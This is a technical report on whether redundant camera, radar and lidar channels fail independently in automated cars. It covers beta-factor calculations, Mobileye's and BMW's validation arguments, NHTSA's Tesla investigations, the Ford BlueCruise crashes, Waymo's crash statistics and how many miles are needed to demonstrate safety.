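The tests on View-of-Delft, OmniHD-Scenes and K-Radar also cover too short a range, ending at between 51 and 72 metres when a car needs 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h. MAN TruckScenes tests vehicle detection out to 150 metres but pedestrian detection only to 75 metres, so missing a pedestrian at stopping distance does not affect the score. The motorway dataset *TruckDrive* (2026) extends beyond 250 metres, but existing methods struggle at long range and high speed even after training on it.

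*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks test detectors in the same types of weather they were trained on, so the results reveal little about performance in unfamiliar weather. Simulations tend to favour radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark that degrades the camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data untouched, because there is no validated model of how bad weather affects radar. That choice was reasonable, but it means the benchmark cannot test how well radar works in rain. Robustness benchmarks also degrade data in different ways, so *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats scores published elsewhere as context rather than as a ranking.

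*SpaRC-AD* (Wolters, Gilg and colleagues, 2025) added radar to a camera-only network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. Detection improved by almost five points. In a test that compared the planned paths with recorded human driving, the share that led to a collision within three seconds hardly changed (0.08% with cameras alone and 0.09% with radar added), but the share within six seconds fell from 2.3% to 1.6%.

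Both networks also drove in a simulator, where each decision affects what happens next. With radar, the driving score rose from 39.9 to 55.6 and the share of routes completed successfully from 10% to 30%. These are large gains, but the test set's name, dev10, suggests ten routes, in which case the number of successes rose from one to three. The simulated radar was also simpler than a real one, and the network used it only up to 50 metres.

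Better planning can help without any new sensor. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes a camera-only system with an improved planner and an added layer that takes risk into account. In a test of 3,625 simulated scenes, these changes cut the number of scenes with an incident by more than half. Each scene lasted five seconds, half the time a Level 3 driver normally has to respond to a transition demand.

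## Whether different sensors fail independently

Average precision measures how many objects a set of sensors finds, but not how often two sensors miss the same object at the same moment, which matters more for a Level 3 car.

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a radar channel, each with its own software, and each misses one hazard in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is the product of the two rates, one in 100 million. Adding the radar would then make missed hazards 10,000 times rarer, which no plausible improvement to the camera alone would achieve. If some of the misses have a shared cause, the gain is much smaller.

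### The beta factor

Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, β. It is the share of each channel's misses that come from a common-cause failure, one that defeats both channels at once. If each channel misses a share *p* of hazards, then

joint miss rate = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The term β*p* covers the shared misses, and the squared term covers other misses that coincide by chance. The table uses a *p* of 1 in 10,000.

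| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both channels miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | – |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | 2 times worse |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 11 times worse |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 100 times worse |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times worse |

Even with β at 1%, the radar detects 99 of every 100 hazards that the camera misses, so it is well worth having. But the simple product is roughly right only if β is no larger than *p*. Shared causes also limit what better sensors can achieve. Halving *p* cuts the independent joint rate to a quarter but cuts β*p* only by half.

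How much a third channel helps depends on whether it fails from the same causes as the other two. Suppose a car has camera, lidar and radar channels and brakes if any of them detects a hazard. If the channels failed independently, all three would miss one hazard in a trillion. If 1% of misses come from a cause that defeats all three, they miss about one in a million, almost the same as two channels would. If that cause defeats only the camera and the lidar, the three together miss about one in 10 billion. Adding radar to a car that already has a camera and a lidar therefore helps far more than adding a second lidar.

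### Braking on one detection or on two

A car that brakes whenever either channel detects something also brakes for every false alarm from either channel. If each channel raises a false alarm for a share *q* of harmless objects, the combined rate is about 2*q*. Requiring both channels to agree cuts the false-alarm rate to *q*² but doubles the misses.

Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise. The car misses a hazard if at least two channels miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the miss rate is about 3*p*² (exactly 3*p*² − 2*p*³). In the table, each channel misses one hazard in 10,000 and raises a false alarm for one harmless object in 10,000.

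| The car brakes if | Misses, independent channels | Misses, 1% shared by all channels | False alarms, independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only channel detects a hazard | 1 in 10,000 | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| either of two does | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 |
| both of two do | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| any of three does | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 3,300 |
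| two of three do | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 33 million |

False alarms matter because harmless objects are far more common than hazards. Suppose a car passes one sign gantry or bridge per kilometre and meets one real obstacle every 100,000 km. If it braked whenever either of two channels reported an obstacle, it would make 20 needless emergency stops for every real obstacle. With two-out-of-three voting, it would make one needless stop for every 330 real obstacles.

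If all channels share 1% of misses, the rules that need only one or two detections out of several each miss about one hazard in a million. Voting then adds almost no missed hazards and prevents nearly all the needless braking. It does worse when a common cause affects only two channels, because they then outvote the third.

### What can defeat several channels at once

| Common cause | What it affects together | What helps |
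|---|---|---|
| Fog, spray or snow | cameras and lidar; heavy snow can also cover the radar | radar, slower driving, a handover |
| Dirt or ice on the windscreen | all the cameras behind it, and a lidar mounted there | heating, wipers, a sensor elsewhere |
| Power supply | every sensor and computer on the circuit | a separate second circuit |
| Computer | every channel whose software runs on it | separate computers |
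| Clock | the timing, and so the position, of objects in every channel | an independent timer |
| Calibration | all sensors aligned to the same wrong reference | continuous checks between sensors |
| Speed reading or lane estimate | every channel that uses it | a second source, safety margins |
| Training data or labels | every network trained on them | separate data, software without machine learning |
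| Planner | every channel, even if all are correct | an independent checker |

Weather can make sensor failures dependent even if it impairs each sensor differently. Suppose 1% of hazards occur in fog, where each of two sensors misses one in 200, while elsewhere each misses one in 20,000. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about one in 10,000. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss about one hazard in 4 million, which is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. If the system detects fog and stays off, the joint rate falls to one in 400 million.

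Snow can be worse than fog. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, it badly impaired both cameras and lidar.

Channels can also fail together because they share inputs, which are harder to notice than shared weather. In the three-channel braking example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which BMW engineers helped to write, every channel uses the car's own speed to calculate the safe distance, and a lane estimate to decide whether an obstacle is in the way. The speed is measured from the wheels, whose exact diameter is uncertain just after the car starts. If the reading were 5% too low, all three channels would underestimate the stopping distance by about 10%. At 130 km/h and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car would start to brake some 13 metres too late, and voting would not catch the error because the channels would agree. The example leaves out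 errors in speed and lane position for simplicity, but a real safety case has to include them.

The framework also describes dependence between sensing and other parts of the car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. A design that responds to a steering failure by braking to a halt may fail on ice, because a slippery road impairs both steering and braking. Lorries are sometimes hard to track because of their length, and colliding with one may also cause different injuries from colliding with a car. An analysis that multiplies average figures for sensing, braking and injury leaves out these dependencies.

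The planner is a different kind of common cause, because its errors add to the sensors' errors. If it misjudges one in a million correctly detected hazards, the car's overall failure rate is at least one in a million, even if the sensors miss only one hazard in 100 million.

### Mobileye's validation argument

Independence also determines how much testing a car needs. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. Testing a complete system against their target would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving, about as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year.

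Mobileye proposes three subsystems, each using a different technology, with a two-out-of-three vote. The subsystems need not be perfectly independent, but Mobileye assumes that the chance of two making the same kind of mistake together is at most *c* times the product of their separate rates. If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* of missing a danger, and at most *p* of reporting a false one, the combined system makes either mistake with a probability of at most 6*cp*². If *c* is 1 and the target is one mistake in a billion hours, each subsystem may make one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Mobileye therefore says it needs on the order of 100,000 hours of validation data instead of a billion.

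Mobileye's later designs have two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. The company says that separating them by sensor type makes them more independent, in the sense that their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. It also says that updates to a subsystem can be validated on the smaller data set. This is an advantage for a company that changes its software often, provided the update does not make the two subsystems' mistakes more alike.

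Voting does not work for questions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs. For these, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, proposes a primary system, a guardian that checks its answer and a fallback that supplies another. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, so its error rate also grows with the square of each system's error rate. The slides present this as a theorem, and one of its conditions is that the systems fail independently.

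BMW relied on similar reasoning for a real Level 3 system. In an illustrative example from its framework, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 50 hours of driving. To keep the risk of a fatal collision in that scenario below one in a billion per hour, the car may fail to react in only one such encounter in 2 million. Proving this directly would take about 2 million successful encounters. With three independent channels that vote, roughly 2,450 re-enactments without a miss in any channel would be enough. If 1% of misses had a cause common to all three, the number would rise to about 20,000, which is a lot for a test track but still a hundredth of the number needed for direct proof.

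### How much independence the argument needs

Treating *c* as constant is a strong assumption, because if a fixed share β of mistakes has a common cause, *c* is roughly β/*p* and grows as the subsystems improve. The table shows how much data is needed to support Mobileye's billion-hour target with 95% confidence. That level of confidence requires error-free driving for about three times the interval between permitted mistakes.

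| Assumption | Permitted rate per subsystem, for each kind of mistake | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent subsystems (*c* = 1) | one in 77,000 hours | 230,000 |
| *c* = 100 | one in 770,000 hours | 2.3 million |
| 1% of mistakes affect all three subsystems | one in 20 million hours | 60 million |
| A single fused system, tested directly | one in a billion hours | 3 billion |

In the third case, separate subsystems still need one-fiftieth as much data as a fused system, but they need about 260 times as much as they would if their failures were independent. A small share of failures with a common cause would therefore undermine the claim that tens of thousands of hours are enough.

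Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) make this objection in a slightly different form in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They measure dependence by the correlation ρ between two systems' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For rare errors the joint rate is about ρ*p* + *p*², so ρ plays almost the same role as β. On their most favourable assumptions, testing a complete perception system against a target safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost €1.16 trillion. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million images and about €40 million. A correlation of only 0.01 would raise it again to 37 billion images and nearly €30 billion.

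Their experiments suggest that correlations are usually far higher. They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to 0.58 and 0.65, while changing only the design of one network made hardly any difference. In a group of five letter-reading networks, each network was right 91% of the time and the majority about 92%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

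Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation more than giving them different data. When each network received a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, the correlation fell to about 0.25. The researchers say that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than five views of a digit do. Their formula still applies, though. To get most of the promised saving, a car maker would need a correlation about as small as each subsystem's own failure rate, which is roughly 0.000014 on their most favourable assumptions, or some 18,000 times lower than 0.25.

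Mobileye's best reply to doubts about independence is based on the physics of the sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that harmless metal objects confuse radar but not cameras, while bad weather impairs cameras but not radar. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the camera then misses objects, while the lidar reports false ones because particles in the air reflect its light. Their calculation treats misses and false detections separately, so they still consider approximate independence likely. They add that frequent false lidar detections would make the car drive slowly, so an emergency stop would be less dangerous.

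The argument that different sensors fail independently is convincing for cameras and radar but only partly for cameras and lidar. Fog creates false lidar echoes close to the car, but it also weakens the echoes from real objects further away, so the lidar can miss the same objects as the camera. Slowing down is a better response, but it only works if the car detects the fog.

Mobileye also uses different methods within each subsystem. The camera subsystem, for example, finds vehicles both by their appearance and by comparing views from several cameras. This should catch some recognition errors, such as mistaking an overturned trailer for open road, but it does not help if glare or dirt has ruined the images.

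Training may be a weaker point for independence. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe an automatic labelling system that uses powerful sensors, such as 360-degree lidar, and a large "teacher" network that smaller networks learn to imitate. If the labelling system regularly missed black tyres, every network trained on its labels could learn to miss them too, whatever sensor it used. BMW's framework addresses this risk by training the radar, lidar and camera channels on independent data sets and by checking the training tools for errors.

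*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a second perception path that does not use AI. Gaps in training data cannot affect such a path, but if it uses the same sensors, the same fog and dirt will affect both paths.

Mobileye no longer bases its safety case on failure rates alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient, and that a system must also avoid unreasonable risks. This added requirement is sensible, but it is not evidence that sensors fail independently. The 2017 paper explains why *c* should be small but does not measure it.

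### How to measure dependence

The most direct way to test whether two sensor channels fail independently is to run both on the same drives and record which hazards each one missed. The log needs a reference other than the two channels, because otherwise it would omit any object that both missed. The reference can be a human reviewer, an extra sensor or the car's own later recordings, since an object missed at 150 metres is often obvious at 30.

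| Condition | Hazards | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss | Expected joint misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Unlit road at night | 1,500 | 30 | 15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Heavy snow | 500 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| All conditions | 10,000 | 138 | 105 | 32 | 1.4 |

Over all conditions, joint misses are about 22 times as common as independence predicts (*c* = 22). Within heavy snow *c* is only 3, because most of the overall dependence comes from snow making both channels worse. The night figure looks high but is uncertain, because it rests on just two joint misses, and the true average number could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 7. A manufacturer could act on the snow result at once but would need more driving on unlit roads before relying on the night result.

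Ordinary driving produces too few misses to show whether the sensors fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that the radar misses no more than 1% of the hazards that the camera misses, engineers need about 300 camera misses with no radar miss among them. If the camera misses one hazard in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about 3 million hazards. Showing directly that both sensors miss the same hazard at most once in a million hazards takes about 3 million too. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, from a mathematical analysis, that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

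Engineers can partly avoid this problem by testing in conditions where misses are common. If the camera misses one dummy in ten in artificial fog, collecting 300 misses takes about 3,000 runs. The result holds only for that kind of fog and dummy, so the manufacturer still has to know how often such conditions occur on real roads.

BMW's framework uses test tracks in this way and keeps the raw sensor recordings so engineers can replay them through each new software version. It also recommends varying several conditions together. In an example with simulated data, a team that changed one factor at a time over 100 runs missed the effect of the stopped vehicle's angle, while a team that tested every combination in 96 runs detected it, because the angle had its largest effect at higher speed. The framework recommends modeling any factor that affects several channels, even if its effect on each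 one is small.

According to the framework, the beta factor (β) is hard to estimate from rare failures. In another of its examples, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters. Even if none of those misses coincided, three are too few to rule out that more than half of all misses are shared.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two statistical models for redundant sensors. The binomial model assumes independent errors. The beta-binomial model allows for dependence, in effect by letting the chance of a miss vary between situations for all the sensors together. The paper identifies shared failure modes as the main threat to the approach. A cautious manufacturer would calculate its risk with both models and treat a large difference as a reason to collect more data.

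Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately corrupt part of the system, can show that a supposed backup fails along with the main part, but only from causes the engineers thought to test. *The Safety Shell* describes tests with errors in the main channel and then in two channels at once. With two channels affected, collisions increased in the layouts that had no unaffected channel to rely on, though even those stayed safe in two of the seven tests. A third channel, despite its limitations, made it possible to keep driving more often. Engineers can run similar tests on a real car by cutting a power circuit, shifting the clock, misaligning a sensor or covering the windscreen with slush.

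Manufacturers could publish how often the camera and radar both miss a hazard in each condition, along with the number of hazards tested and the distance at which a late detection counts as a miss. This would reveal little about how their software works. Separate miss rates for the two sensors are not enough, because the same pair of rates is compatible with a joint rate of one in 10,000 or one in 100 million.

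## What crashes, investigations and mileage show

Manufacturers do not publish how often their sensors miss the same hazard, so outsiders have to judge the designs by crashes, investigations and mileage. Most of this evidence comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and from Waymo's Level 4 taxis. There is almost no public evidence on Level 3 cars.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

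On 17 October 2024 the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, in response to four reported crashes in poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including newer models. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

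NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". It is not investigating whether cameras alone are enough. A car with radar could have the same defect, and a camera-only car could avoid it by always warning its driver in time.

The case is based on nine crashes with Full Self-Driving in use, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the glare or airborne dust that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

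A late alert does little good at motorway speed. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 44 metres before braking, then another 60 metres while braking to a stop at 7 m/s². To stop in time, even an attentive driver therefore needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the other six would have happened regardless. NHTSA says its concerns apply to the updated system as well as the original one.

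The true number of crashes is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. In December 2025 Tesla sent the agency data on 22 reported incidents and asked for confidential treatment. In a separate audit, opened with NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency is examining why Tesla filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

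*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deaths in which a Tesla system was reportedly in use. Redactions in the federal records make it hard to tell what part the system played, so these crashes add little to the argument about visibility.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. As an invented example, if owners had driven 5 billion miles on Full Self-Driving, and visibility was seriously impaired for one mile in a thousand, nine crashes would be one per 560 million miles of all driving but one per 560,000 miles of impaired driving. The first rate would look excellent and the second alarming. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would be enough to calculate the first rate but not the second.

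These crashes give critics of camera-only cars a fair argument, because they happened in conditions where cameras are expected to struggle for physical reasons, and some involved vehicles ahead, which radar detects well. The investigation is strong evidence that Tesla's cameras and warnings, as fitted to these cars, could not safely support a driver who was reading. It is weaker evidence about what cameras could do with better software, and it did not compare these cars with similar ones that had radar.

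### NHTSA's demands for evidence

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, several of which would produce the measurements that the sensor debate lacks. The agency wants the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the accuracy of its speed measurements in each. It also wants a timeline of how the system responds to poor visibility, from when fog or dust first comes into view to when the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages.

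For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for the speed at impact, the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and the software updates installed. It also wants Tesla to assess whether the company's method of feeding raw camera data to the network would have helped. The agency counts a crash if Full Self-Driving was active at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand, even if the system switched off just before impact.

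Other requests concern the driver. NHTSA listed 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each one implies more capability than the system has. It also asked which activities Tesla considers acceptable behind the wheel, and why Tesla softened the alert for degraded vision in 2024.

In Request 4, NHTSA asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are still not public. Tesla had submitted it during the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA wrote that it "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system. The agency asked for the test records, emails, meeting notes and technical reports behind the document, and for an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

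Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* reports that Musk wrote in private messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed at the time, and that adding ordinary radar made driving less safe than using cameras alone. Imaging radars are now on the market, so his first objection no longer applies.

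Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the tests. By early December no public version of the answers had appeared, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.

The answers may not be made public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a memo from the earlier phase, records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so there was no public version.

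### Unexpected braking

NHTSA's other Tesla inquiry concerned the opposite mistake, braking when nothing is in the way. The agency opened it on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, which Tesla built around the time it removed radar.

According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, the agency counted reports about 25,900 cars, or nearly 4% of those covered. It identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

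The absence of collisions is plausible. If a car loses 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 8.9 × 1.5 = 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 metres, while one following half a second behind starts with less than 16 metres and has almost no margin.

NHTSA closed the case mainly because the braking had not led to collisions, reports had dwindled, and the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. It received reports of 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

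Both sides of the sensor debate can cite this case. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This contradicts the simple version of Musk's argument, that removing a conflicting sensor makes a car drive more smoothly. However, Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, and reports later almost disappeared without any new sensor, which suggests the software was more to blame than the cameras. The fall in complaints overstates the improvement if owners stopped reporting the problem, and NHTSA noted that complaints had risen and fallen with publicity.

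The decision to close the investigation also depends on the human driver being ready to press the accelerator. A Level 3 driver who is reading would not do so within a second, so the same fault could slow the car much further in fast traffic. NHTSA's published reasons do not address whether cars that brake less readily also miss more real obstacles, the trade-off it is asking about in the visibility case.

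### Two Fords and three stopped cars

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. According to NHTSA, its cruise control and collision assistance use cameras and radar, so its crashes are evidence about the combination of sensors that opponents of lidar favour.

On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that it was night and the Ford was travelling at nearly 75 mph (120 km/h). A witness who had changed lanes to avoid the Honda said its tail or hazard lights were not lit, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

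Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either crash.

The NTSB put most of the blame on people. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and driving about 27 mph over the speed limit. The board attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and criticised Ford for allowing such speeds while the system was active. In its press release, it made recommendations on performance standards, driver monitoring, speeding and crash data, but did not call for any particular sensor.

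Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. This is a limited defence, because if every part worked as designed and the car still drove into a stopped vehicle at full speed, the cause was a performance limitation, which neither a spare radar nor a second computer would fix. In its own investigation, NHTSA identified limitations in how these cars detect stationary vehicles. Michael Graham, a member of the NTSB, complained to Spotlight PA that carmakers explain such limitations only in the owner's manual.

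Even late braking would have reduced the impact speed in San Antonio. If the car had recognised the Honda only 60 metres away, about as far as dipped headlights reach, and started braking at 7 m/s² half a second later, it would have hit the Honda at about 51 mph instead of 75, with less than half the kinetic energy.

Supporters of lidar have in mind hazards such as an unlit car stopped on a dark motorway, which is hard for both cameras and radar. The published findings do not establish whether the Ford's radar missed the Honda or whether the radar detected it and the software ignored the echo. If the software ignored it, better software or a radar that measures height might have been enough without lidar.

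Two crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate, and the cars were from 2022, before imaging radar was common. The crashes do show that two sensor types did not guarantee any reaction to a stopped car. At Level 3, a driver looking at a phone is using the system as intended, so a car that reacts as these two did could not safely offer Level 3 on an open motorway.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo has the largest record of driving with nobody at the wheel, and all its taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, which Fortune reported in November 2026.

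To compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, Waymo divides the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, whoever caused them, by its driverless mileage. For the human rate, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the areas where it operates, weighted towards the places where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of all injury crashes.

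Critics question the correction for unreported crashes more often than any other step, because it raises the human crash rate. Without it, the human rate would be 68% as high, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, compared with 82% lower with the correction.

Chance cannot plausibly explain Waymo's lower number of injury crashes. If comparable drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, an assumed round figure, they would have had 810 in 270 million miles, against about 146 for Waymo. The larger uncertainty is who the comparable drivers are. They include drunk, tired and inexperienced people in old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and professionally maintained. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the average driver, but not how much safer it is than a sober, alert driver in a new car.

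Waymo's record is strong evidence for its system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo has no fleet without lidar driving the same streets. Waymo has also driven mostly on city streets, where a car needs far less detection range than at 130 km/h.

Waymo's difficulties on freeways in 2026 show that more sensors do not solve every problem. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its service on city streets continued, with more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no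 fix, according to Carscoops.

Waymo's sensors almost certainly detected the row of patrol cars, but the software probably failed to recognize that they were blocking the road on purpose. Karpathy's argument that measuring distance is easier than understanding a scene fits these incidents well. Lidar can still be useful, because a car has to both detect the patrol cars and interpret what they are doing.

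### Road tests between rival cars

Direct tests avoid some of these problems because every car faces the same situations. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-information platform, tested 36 cars with Level 2 systems. Six of the scenarios took place on a closed motorway and included road works and an animal crossing the road. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X, which use cameras alone, did best in these, passing five each. The Aito M9, which has lidar and Huawei's driving software, passed three.

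The test is good evidence that software can matter more than the number of sensor types, but poor evidence of how much better the Teslas are. If two equally good cars had eight passes between them, one would still win by at least five passes to three about 55% of the time. The two Teslas also run closely related software, so their results are not independent. None of Dongchedi's six scenarios focused on dense fog or a low sun, the conditions in which camera-only cars are most likely to fail.

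Mark Rober, an American engineer who makes YouTube videos, got the opposite result in March 2025 in a test that included such conditions. A Tesla hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, and drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A car with a Luminar lidar stopped each time. Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's older system, instead of Full Self-Driving, and Luminar had an obvious interest in the outcome. Painted walls are not a hazard on real roads, so only the fog and rain results matter for the sensor debate.

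Both tests are easy to misuse, because the choice of scenarios largely determines which car wins. Ordinary hazards in good visibility favor cars with good software, while fog and painted walls favor cars with a sensor that measures distance. Neither test weighted its scenarios to match real roads, as a fair test would. Both also used Level 2 cars, whose makers can rely on the driver to deal with a missed obstacle.

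### How many miles are enough

Carmakers often cite large mileages as proof of safety. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driving system can cover a very long distance without a death and still be worse than an average driver. If deaths happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

e^(−*rn*)

To show with 95% confidence that a system does no worse than *r*, a company needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5%. That gives

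*n* = ln(20) / *r* = 3.0 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 272 million miles

Every death raises the requirement.

| Deaths recorded | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Even a system twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 272 million miles without a death. A company that wants a reasonable chance of success therefore has to plan for several times that distance.

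Waymo has now driven about the minimum distance, but its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison that counts every death in crashes involving human-driven cars, regardless of fault, must also count this one. Injury crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so Waymo's figures for them are much more informative.

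There is much less evidence for Level 3. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the companies that sold or leased Level 3 cars to the public, appear not to have published how far customers drove or how often they crashed with the system on. The distances must be small. The commuter described earlier, who spends 20 minutes in a suitable jam on 220 days a year, would use the system for 73 hours a year and cover 2,200 km (about 1,370 miles) at an average of 30 km/h. At that rate, Honda's 100 leased cars would together cover 137,000 miles a year and need about 2,000 years to reach 272 million miles. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need about 20 years.

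Motorway deaths are rarer per mile than deaths on other roads, and deaths in slow traffic jams are rarer still. If the relevant rate were half the national average, the required distance would double to 545 million miles. A record without deaths from DRIVE PILOT or Personal Pilot L3 would therefore be reassuring but would show almost nothing about safety at 130 km/h.

Injury crashes are a more practical measure than deaths. At the assumed rate of three per million miles, a company can show that its system does no worse by driving one million miles without an injury crash. The 10,000 cars would cover that distance in about a month. Injury crashes are probably rarer than that in slow traffic, so the required distance would be longer, but still feasible. Carmakers could therefore publish useful Level 3 injury figures long before they had driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

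### Why the records do not isolate the sensors

Even a perfect crash count for every company would not show which sensors are best, because the cars drive on different roads. Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving widely, on roads they choose themselves, while Waymo chooses the streets it serves. Suppose two systems each have one injury crash per million motorway miles and four per million city miles. If one does 90% of its driving on motorways and the other does 90% in cities, the first has 1.3 injury crashes per million miles and the second 3.7. The first system's crash rate would be 65% lower only because it drives more on motorways.

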